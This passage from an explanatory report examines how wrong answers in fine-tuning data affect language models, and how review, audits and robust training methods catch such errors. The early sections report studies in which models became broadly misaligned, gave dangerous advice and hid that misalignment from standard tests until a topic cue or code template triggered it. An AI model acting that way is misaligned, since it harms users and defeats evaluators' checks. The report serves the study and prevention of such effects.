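The paper also warns that even small amounts of subtle error are uniquely dangerous, but in the table, subtle errors did no measurable harm at shares below 75%. They did more harm than obvious errors at 90% and less at 75%.

The test could have missed some misalignment. It ran at temperature 0, so a model with a 20% chance of a harmful answer to every question could score zero. Harmful answers can also come from error rather than malice. One finance model told a user to pour water on a burning pan of oil, which is dangerous, but a model that had simply learned to answer everything wrongly might give the same advice.

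The threshold differed in other experiments. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, but only at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, before the models' own answers showed any change.

The number of wrong answers seems to matter less than their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, had at least as strong an effect, while 1% was not enough. These training sets contained no good answers. When 600 wrong answers were mixed with 5,400 right ones, they had no visible effect on the GPT-4o models above, although the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison.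 Some examples also have more influence than others. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

### Do honest mistakes have this effect?

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a model, nearly always in one subject. Human writers in a campaign are usually trying to be right, and their mistakes are scattered among good answers. The experiments also started from finished assistants, whereas demonstrations are usually used to train a base model before preference training.

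In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels by how wrong they were. For a problem whose correct answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gives 110, while a very wrong one misreads most of the problem and gives 240. After training on the mildest mathematics errors, 4% of answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less probable the wrong answers were under the original model, the more misaligned the model became after training on them.

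This fits the authorship explanation, since an honest person could give an answer that the model already rates as plausible. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest a related cause, a conflict between what the model outputs and what it still represents as true. After training, their models gave wrong answers but still assigned the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

The 4% figure may have nothing to do with the errors. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 4.5–5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on harmless statements of taste. This is only a rough baseline because the experiments also differed in other ways.

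A correct demonstration might cause the same conflict if it contradicts outdated knowledge in the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raised this possibility but tested only false versions of facts. For 11 of 12 facts, models were less misaligned after training on answers from a coherent story in which the false version was true than after training on answers from an instruction to assert it. A writer who explains why an old answer is out of date may therefore do less harm than one who only states the new answer, though the experiment did not test this.

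Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on mistakes people actually made. They trained GPT-4o on insecure functions from public software, naturally occurring incorrect mathematics solutions, and a set of questions and answers with faults such as missing context. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and their toxic persona feature was barely active. This is reassuring, but models became incoherent after only 5–10 training steps, so the coherent ones may have seen few of the mistakes.

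In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the highest-voted or the most downvoted answer to each of a set of chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since the highest-voted answers also had this effect, errors can't be the only cause. Training an assistant on any unfamiliar text may weaken its earlier safety training.

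Results from model-written data may also overstate the risk from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, collected web documents on themes such as villains and domination. Training on the human-written text did not reliably make models misaligned, even after the researchers added matching prompts and cleaned up the formatting. When models were trained on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents, up to 10.8% of their answers were misaligned. These pairs also looked more like normal assistant conversations, which could explain part of the difference.

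### Good answers can hide the problem

A model can also learn to associate a bad author with one topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The same pattern appeared when 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. The model looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to put them in a Python template.

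A model can learn to associate the nurse's disclaimer with medical prompts. In the same way, if one writer's tax answers are consistently reckless, the model could learn to treat tax questions as a cue for recklessness and still pass a general test. Scattered mistakes don't provide such a cue. The poisoned recipes were far worse than ordinary slips, so the experiment shows how the effect can go unnoticed but doesn't show how likely it is in a campaign.

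### Can further training reverse it?

Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so the good examples didn't have to be about the same subject as the bad ones.

The speed of this recovery may be partly misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and another round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

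Larger amounts of good data can still remove most of the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python template. Preference training after SFT gives developers a similar chance to reduce the effect. To check whether it worked, they can reword the standard questions to resemble the topics where reviewers found the most errors.

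## How do review, audits and rewriting work, and what do they miss?

Reviewers are supposed to catch a bad demonstration before a model trains on it. AI companies publish little about how they do this, but two projects from 2025 describe it in detail. One is PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by the Polish government. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 university graduates wrote or adapted about 47,000 prompts and answers. New writers trained for four weeks, the team met weekly, and a senior colleague with a doctorate reviewed every item and sent the writer comments.

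The other is an OpenAI project described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks, each with an example of finished work, from experts in 44 occupations. It uses the tasks to test models, not to train them, but the experts' work resembles a long demonstration.

### One answer, step by step

Take the earlier answer that an egg needs six to ten minutes, and a little less in the mountains, which is backwards.

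Software first checks the form of an answer, such as whether it is in the right language or duplicates another, but this check does not catch the egg answer. A language model may also screen answers. In GDPval, OpenAI's models flagged missing files and tasks that looked too simple. The experts treated these flags as suggestions because models make mistakes, and the models could not change anything.

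A reviewer then compares the answer with the guidelines. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that selected test tasks for AI agents, reviewers could accept an item, flag it for repair, reject it or pass an uncertain case to someone else. Suppose the reviewer returns the egg answer because it doesn't say which time gives a runny yolk. The writer adds that detail and doesn't change the sentence about mountains. The new version should go through review again, as corrected items did in *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of how well models follow instructions.

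Successive reviewers may have different expertise. In GDPval, a generalist checked whether a task met the project's requirements, someone from the occupation checked whether it was realistic, and a third expert worked with the writer until the task was good enough. In *DataSpace* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks, reviewers could not see one another's verdicts until they had locked their own. This stops a second reviewer from relying on the first one's approval.

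Suppose the second reviewer marks the advice about mountains as wrong, but the first did not object to it. An adjudicator then has to decide which reviewer is right. *DataSpace* had adjudicators decide by the evidence rather than by majority vote. A majority vote would keep the mistake if most of the voters shared the misconception. Someone else then rechecks the corrected answer.

Adjudication can be a lot of work. In *KathaTrace* (2026), a project on stories told in pictures, three reviewers each checked all 5,000 records. They were unanimous on 4,101, which left 899 (18%) for adjudication.

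Auditors check a sample from each batch of finished answers. By this point, each GDPval task had gone through at least three human reviews, and five on average. Even so, experts who later graded the tasks rated 8.4% of them underspecified.

### What two reviews leave behind

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see. If the two reviews are independent, the share still wrong is

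0.10 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6%

This assumes that the reviewers correct the errors they catch. If they reject those 84 answers instead, the set shrinks and the 16 remaining errors make up 1.7% of it.

If the reviewers are independent, the second is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. Suppose instead that no reviewer can recognise 30 of the 100 errors, because everyone shares the same false beliefs. The first reviewer still catches 60, but all 60 come from the other 70.

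| Errors left in 1,000 answers | Independent reviews | 30 errors that no reviewer recognises |
|---|---|---|
| After one review | 40 | 40 |
| After two | 16 | 31 |
| After three | 6 | 30 |

With shared blind spots, the second review removes only nine errors and the third removes about one.

A developer can't easily tell these cases apart by comparing reviewers. Suppose two people review the same original answers separately and find *a* and *b* errors, of which *m* are the same. If they work independently, a standard estimate of the total number of errors is

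a × b / m

Suppose there are 100 errors and two reviewers each find 60. If they find errors independently, they have 36 in common, and the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If neither can recognise 30 of the errors, they have about 51 in common, and the estimate is only 70 because it leaves out those 30. The reviewers also agree more often in the second case, which can be mistaken for a sign of good review.

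Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that widely used datasets contain many errors despite high agreement between annotators. Pęzik and colleagues did not calculate agreement, because they considered it unsuitable for tasks such as writing emails. They also give no error rate in their account of quality control, so it is unclear how well their reviews worked.

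How a developer recruits reviewers affects what those reviewers miss. OpenAI's researchers first read all the GDPval tasks themselves, then promoted the best writers to reviewers and had the best reviewers find and train others. Reviewers chosen this way know the work well, but they resemble the writers and one another. The researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved, which gave some protection against shared blind spots. A third reviewer with a different background would probably help more than another promoted writer.

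Some campaigns review only a sample of the work a second time. In one OpenAI project from 2024, a more experienced person rechecked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. In the independent example, a second review of 14% of the answers would remove about three of the 40 remaining errors. Such spot checks can identify a careless contractor, but they remove few errors from the data.

### What can an audit establish?

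An auditor who checks 100 random answers and finds no errors hasn't shown that the batch is free of them. If a share *p* of a large batch is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

If an audit of 100 answers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 wrong answers in a batch of 10,000. For a sample of n answers, the limit is roughly 3/n, so finding no errors in 300 answers would lower it to 1%. This assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the true rate could be as high as about 5% even when they find none in a sample of 100.

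The limit is lower when the sample covers much of the batch. If a batch has 200 answers and the auditor checks 100 and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can conclude with the same confidence that at most four of the other 100 are wrong, or 2% of the batch.

Audits that find errors can also give an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If an audit finds five errors in 100 answers, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. If it finds 25 errors in 500 answers, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to 3.3% to 7.3%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that experts check enough items for a confident estimate, usually at least 500. It also reports that most projects don't justify their sample size and publish a single figure without a confidence interval.

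Klie and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, acceptance sampling, for developers who only need to decide whether a batch is good enough. An inspector accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of faults in a sample, as the US military did with deliveries of equipment. For instance, the inspector might accept a batch if 100 random answers contain at most two errors. A large batch with a 1% error rate would then pass 92% of the time, and one with a 6% error rate would pass 6% of the time.

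An inspector can save more work by checking a small sample first and taking another only if the result is unclear. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with the same statistical guarantees. However, it doesn't give the developer an estimate of the error rate.

When a batch fails an audit, the developer has to review the rest of it, or find out what caused the errors and look for more of the same kind. If auditors find five errors in a sample of 100 answers from a batch of 10,000 and fix only those five, roughly 495 others remain.

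An overall audit is also bad at finding a systematic error on a rare topic. Suppose a batch of 10,000 answers includes 100 about medicine doses, and 50 of them are wrong. Those 50 are only 0.5% of the batch, so a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. A developer who worries about doses should audit them separately. Software that looks for suspicious answers can also find such errors, but Klie and colleagues advise against estimating the error rate from the answers it selects, because those answers aren't a random sample.

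Auditors can only find departures from whatever they treat as correct. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit of training and test data about rule-based decisions. Three people examined 400 random items out of 6,913, without seeing the expected results or one another's answers, and then discussed their disagreements. But they assumed that the original labels were right, so the audit could not establish whether every label was correct. Similarly, auditors who check demonstrations against the guidelines will approve an answer that repeats a mistake in the guidelines.

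Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were much too low. In *FrontierMath* (2024), Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A later Epoch AI article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a corrected version that changed or dropped 42% of the problems.

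Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest (38%), so the hardest problems don't explain the gap. The set of problems had changed since 2024, and the later review may have applied a stricter standard. These problems also take experts hours or days to solve, so a second reviewer with less time could plausibly have accepted the same convincing but wrong solutions as the first.

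### Reviewing with a model's help

OpenAI tested this kind of assistance with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, to create examples for training and testing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. The researchers thought the contractors caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

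McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they judged that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to "flawless" answers only 6% of the time.

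This experiment measured faults that a first rater had missed in ChatGPT's training data, not how often people make mistakes when writing demonstrations. The 24% applies only to the answers that CriticGPT flagged. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all "flawless" answers, its critiques would have exposed no more bad answers overall than a second contractor working alone. Some reviewers may also have marked down good answers because the critiques sounded convincing.

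CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and deleted or changed those they disagreed with, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

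Critiques from an early version of the critic model made no significant difference when contractors had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critic models could introduce consistent biases of their own.

Models have improved greatly since then. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research papers. People examined the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%), but considered only 86 substantive. When the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers, the checker caught 60% of them overall, 67% of those in formulas and 56% of those in ordinary text.

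A model that catches 60% of errors can be more useful than another person who catches 60%, if the model misses different errors. In the example with 30 errors that no human reviewer recognises, two human reviews left 31 errors. A third would leave 30, while a model that catches 60% of whatever remains, including the errors people can't recognise, would leave about 13.

Some evidence suggests that people and models miss different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among those who handled submissions, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, not counts of errors, and only 14% said that the AI review had changed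 their view of the submission.

Different models also miss partly different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a developer combines several systems.

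All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Demonstrations can have the same fault. An answer about taking aspirin every day might not mention bleeding, even though every sentence in it is true. Reviewers can guard against this by listing what a good answer must contain before they read the writer's version.

AI assistance seems to work well when reviewers need to find specific facts in documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files in debt cases, with or without a tool that cited the relevant passages. Those with the tool made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24–34% faster. This task is closer to checking a demonstration's citations than to deciding whether its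 advice is sensible.

*AgentHop* (2026), a set of questions about scientific papers, applied a similar idea to written answers. GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the cited sources and gave the results to human reviewers as a guide. Such a record saves reviewers from searching for the source of every claim, but it may draw their attention away from anything the model didn't list. A pass after the human audit removed another 32 items.

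Subject experts outperformed the best models on some of the tasks in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. The comparison used models from 2025, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

### Correct it, return it or reject it?

The quickest way to fix a fault is usually for the reviewer to correct it directly, but this can spread a few editors' habits across many answers. Suppose a campaign has 50 writers and three editors, and each group divides its work equally. Each writer's habits would appear in 2% of the answers, but if the editors rewrote everything, each editor's habits could appear in a third.

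A model can learn a habit from a small number of answers. Early versions of the PLLuM models alternated between Polish and English punctuation in emails, and fewer than 100 carefully written emails were enough to make them follow the Polish rules. The developers wanted this change, but an editor with a favourite way of opening emails could have a similar effect by accident.

Editors also make changes that nobody asked for. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group comment on model-written answers and another group edit the answers in line with those comments. At first, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The team had such answers edited again, which gave 3,274 answers with both a bad edit and a good one. Bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues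 suggest this is because deleting text is easier than writing it. Editors also had to summarise their changes, which makes it easier to check whether an edit addresses the comments.

A rewrite can add errors too. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of these, wrongly objects to 5% of the good answers, and makes a new mistake in 10% of the answers they rewrite. If E answers are wrong before a round of review, the number wrong afterwards is

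0.4E + 0.1 × (0.6E + 0.05 × (1,000 − E))

The first round leaves about 50 wrong answers instead of 40. The next two leave 28 and 18, and further rounds reduce the number to about 9 but no lower. At that point, reviewers add mistakes as fast as they remove them, mostly by rewriting answers that were already good. A developer can lower this limit by requiring reviewers to state what is wrong before they change anything, and by having someone else check the changes.

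Returning an answer to its writer takes longer than having the reviewer rewrite it, but it keeps the writer's own style and can prevent the next mistake. It also teaches writers what reviewers like. PLLuM's guidelines told writers to avoid categorical statements except about indisputable facts. For example, the model was supposed to say that whether coffee is better than tea depends on individual preferences. A writer who isn't sure which facts a reviewer considers indisputable can hedge everything to avoid having work returned. This makes answers vaguer for users even though the reviewer sees fewer faults.

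Pay and dismissal can add to this pressure. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of ratings, Scale AI removed the work of people it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. This removes careless work, and Wang and colleagues found that outlying judgements of helpfulness tended to be mistaken. But it can remove someone who is right when everyone else is wrong, so an expert should check some of the disputed answers first.

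Rejecting answers adds no new mistakes and doesn't spread an editor's style, but it changes which topics the data covers. Suppose a batch has 900 easy prompts, 5% of them with wrong answers, and 100 hard prompts, 55% of them with wrong answers. If reviewers find and reject every wrong answer, 855 easy prompts and 45 hard ones remain. The share of hard prompts falls from 10% to 5%, even though these are where examples would help the model most.

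In *MedHorizon* (2026), a set of questions about medical videos, reviewers revised a faulty item if they could trace the correction to the original medical annotation, and otherwise removed it. The rule suited reviewers who were not physicians because it kept them from inventing medical answers. The equivalent for demonstrations is to correct an answer only when the reviewer can point to a source or calculation that shows what it should say.

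Some answers are too poor to correct. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most people had rated unhelpful, because editors would have had to rewrite them from scratch. A developer can instead reject the answer, keep the prompt and give it to another writer. The writing benchmark *HoWToBench* (2026) replaced 137 of its 1,302 human-written texts with model-written ones that experts preferred.

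Whether to fix, return or reject an answer depends on the fault. A reviewer can safely fix a slip in arithmetic, but should return the work to a writer who keeps misreading questions, because the writer needs to see it. If nobody on the project can check a claim, the reviewer should reject the answer or remove the claim. The developer should keep every version and record who changed it, so that they can test a model's output for editors' habits as well as writers'.

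## Can training methods compensate for flawed demonstrations?

Review doesn't catch every mistake, so researchers have looked for ways to train a good model on data that includes some wrong demonstrations. These methods replace suspect answers, give less weight to answers from unreliable writers, or skip answers to which the model assigns low probability. Each method relies on some sign that an answer is wrong, and fails when that sign is misleading.

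### Replacing answers with better ones

A model can outperform the people whose answers it learned from, so some of its answers may be good enough to replace theirs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called iterative label refinement (ILR). Each round has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
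2. Train a separate copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the other half.
4. Ask people to compare the old and new answers to each prompt.
5. Where they prefer the new answer, put it in the dataset, but replace no more than 15% of all answers per round, starting with the choices people were surest of.
6. Train the base model again, from the beginning, on the whole updated dataset.

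The halves are crossed because a model tends to repeat mistakes in its training data. If a writer claims in a demonstration that eggs cook faster in the mountains, a model trained on it will probably give the same answer, and people will have no better answer to choose. The other copy was not trained on that demonstration, but it may still make the mistake if other writers made it in the other half.

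Ye and colleagues also tried replacing answers without having anyone compare them, and results got worse on every task. They suggest this was model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on unchecked model output.

Comparisons also matter because the model's answers can be worse than the originals. Suppose writers are right on 900 of 1,000 prompts and the model is right on 700, with only the writer right on 250 and only the model right on 50. Replacing every answer without comparing would lose five right answers for every one it gained. People who pick the right answer 80% of the time would still replace 50 good answers and fix only 40 bad ones. They would need to choose correctly more than 83% of the time to improve the data. Ye and colleagues expect the data to improve as long as people choose correctly more than half the time, but that holds only if the model is right at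 least as often as the writers.

### Changing the data or changing the model

Instead of people, most of the experiments used a small model to write the demonstrations and another version of it to compare the answers. Larger models trained on the small model's answers outperformed it in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, but fell well short of the same models trained on correct answers.

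Ye and colleagues compared ILR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons to change the model instead of the data. DPO needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the SFT model it started from, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

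The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved when a 2-billion-parameter model supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. The last row shows a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong comparisons.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

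ILR also did better in the three other combinations of task and model. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff in DPO when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. With a small β, the model learns the mistakes in the comparisons, but with a large β, it can't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. ILR avoids this because each new model starts from the base model and doesn't inherit its predecessor's errors.

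DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always correct. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, the method InstructGPT used.

### Writers in a hurry

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and were not allowed to search for information. One instruction asked for an explanation of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker described a natural forest that is missing from maps. The model explained the method correctly, and the worker who compared the two answers chose the model's.

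Workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. In both rounds, for more than 20% of the prompts, they were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. The researchers capped replacements at 10%, so at most 100 answers changed per round.

ILR improved Llama 3 70B more than DPO did. With a small β, the gains from DPO came quickly and then levelled off, and with a large β they came only slowly.

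This is the best evidence for ILR, since people wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. However, GPT-4o judged the final models, and it may have favoured the model-written style that ILR had added to the data.

The mistakes were also the kind that another worker can easily spot, such as misreading "random forest" in a hurry. Comparisons can't correct a mistaken belief that everyone shares. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make when a task is too hard for them.

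Refinement may also be limited without such comparisons. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which a strong model reads a weak model's answers and then writes its own. The paper assumes that the strong model has several hidden ways of responding and uses the weak answers to infer which one is wanted. Flawed answers only partly reveal which, so under these assumptions some error remains however much data there is. The proof doesn't cover ILR, where people's choices add information.

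### How much weight should each writer get?

When several people answer the same question, a developer can trust some of them more than others. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance. Writer A is right 90% of the time and writer B 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The odds that A is right are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the odds that B is right are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If they disagree, the odds that A is right are 9/1.5 = 6, a probability of about 86%.

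Logarithms turn this division into a subtraction, so each writer's vote can have a fixed weight:

A: ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2

B: ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4

A outweighs five writers like B, but not six. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

The developer doesn't need an answer key to estimate these accuracies, but does need at least three writers. Two writers with accuracies a and b agree on this share of questions:

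½ + ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Writers A and B agree on 58% of questions, but so would two writers who are each right 70% of the time. A third writer, C, agrees with A on 74% of questions and with B on 56%. If all three are right more often than not, these agreement rates are possible only if A is right 90% of the time, B 60% and C 80%.

This is hard to apply to demonstrations, because few prompts get several answers and good answers can differ in wording. Instead, the developer could check a sample of each writer's work, use the results to set a weight for that writer, and multiply the loss on the writer's demonstrations by that weight. But this helps only where writers cover the same topics. If B wrote all the answers about tax, multiplying the loss on those answers by 0.4 doesn't change which answers fit the tax data best.

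### Learning the weights during training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each person's reliability while the model trains, even if every item has only one label. Their method works on tasks with K fixed options, such as classifying a comment as toxic, neutral or healthy. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(y | x, i) = βᵢ · p(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

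Here βᵢ is the reliability of person i, and training adjusts it together with the model. It increases for people whose labels fit the patterns the model has learned from everyone's data, and decreases for the others.

A low β makes the model learn less from that person. Compared with ordinary training, each label's push on the model is multiplied by

βp / (βp + (1 − β)/K)

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the observed label a probability of 5%. The label keeps 64% of its influence on training if it comes from someone with a β of 0.9, but only 2% if it comes from someone with a β of 0.1. Under REALM, a label that contradicts the model therefore keeps most of its influence when the person is reliable and loses nearly all of it when they are not.

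The researchers tested REALM on labels from real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each annotator's pattern of errors from several labels per item, then combines the labels before training.

| | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
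|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM did best on the first three datasets. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so quality varied more than it would in most annotation campaigns. REALM made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality.

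With simulated annotators, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The largest gain was 50 points, on two-option questions where two of the three annotators were right only 10% of the time. Most of the labels were wrong, so ordinary training taught the model to prefer wrong answers. Real annotators are unlikely to produce such a high share of wrong labels.

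REALM can't yet train a model on written demonstrations, because an essay has no equivalent of a random guess among K options. A campaign could still use it on reviewers' verdicts, if the reviewers choose from fixed options such as accept, repair or reject. It works less well with only two options, because knowledge is then harder to tell from guessing. On the two-option questions, REALM gave annotators who were right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28 to 0.44. The largest model in the experiments had only 780 million parameters.

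### Letting the model find the errors

Other methods try to detect wrong answers, without using comparisons or writers' names, whereas SCAR selects answers by style. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. If these answers are consistent with the one in the dataset, RobustFT treats the dataset's answer as clean. Otherwise, the model answers again with similar clean examples in its prompt, and a further step combines this answer with the reasoned one. RobustFT keeps the half of these combined answers that the model is most confident about and trains the model on them together with the clean ones.

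Luo and colleagues tested this on benchmark questions with deliberately added errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% on MMLU without any fine-tuning.

| Share of wrong training answers | Ordinary SFT | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59.5 | 68.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 68.0 |
| 70% | 37.3 | 67.6 |

RobustFT prevented the damage, but the model scored at most three points higher than it did without fine-tuning. The score hardly depends on the error rate, probably because the model itself supplies or confirms most of the answers. RobustFT may therefore be better at preserving a model's existing knowledge than at adding to it.

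Simply asking a model to choose good training data did not work. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, this approach scored 59.1% on MMLU, slightly below training on all the data.

RobustFT treats an answer as correct if it matches the model's own. If the model answers that eggs cook faster in the mountains, RobustFT will accept the writers' identical mistake and flag the correct answer. It could also flag a specialist's answer that contains a fact the model never learned.

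*ReSURE* (2025), a later method for conversations, suppresses unreliable answers during training without a separate filtering step. As the researchers added lower-quality conversations, its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 7.13 to 7.4, while a conventional method's score fell by 0.75.

### Skipping what the model finds improbable

Loss truncation is simpler. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, first train a model on all the data, then continue training but skip the examples with the highest loss. The first stage is needed because losses early in training are a poor guide to which examples are bad. It also lets the model learn fluent writing from examples with false content.

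One study examined 300 news headlines written by people and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, so high loss was a useful sign of unsupported facts. During training, the study skipped the 60% of examples with the highest loss.

People rated the factual accuracy of the resulting headlines at 3.79 on average, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. But Kang and Hashimoto had also kept only the most probable tenth of the model's outputs. Truncation and this filtering together cut a measure of variety from 0.98 to 0.12, while truncation alone lowered it only to 0.88. They note that their method favours headlines that are easy to predict.

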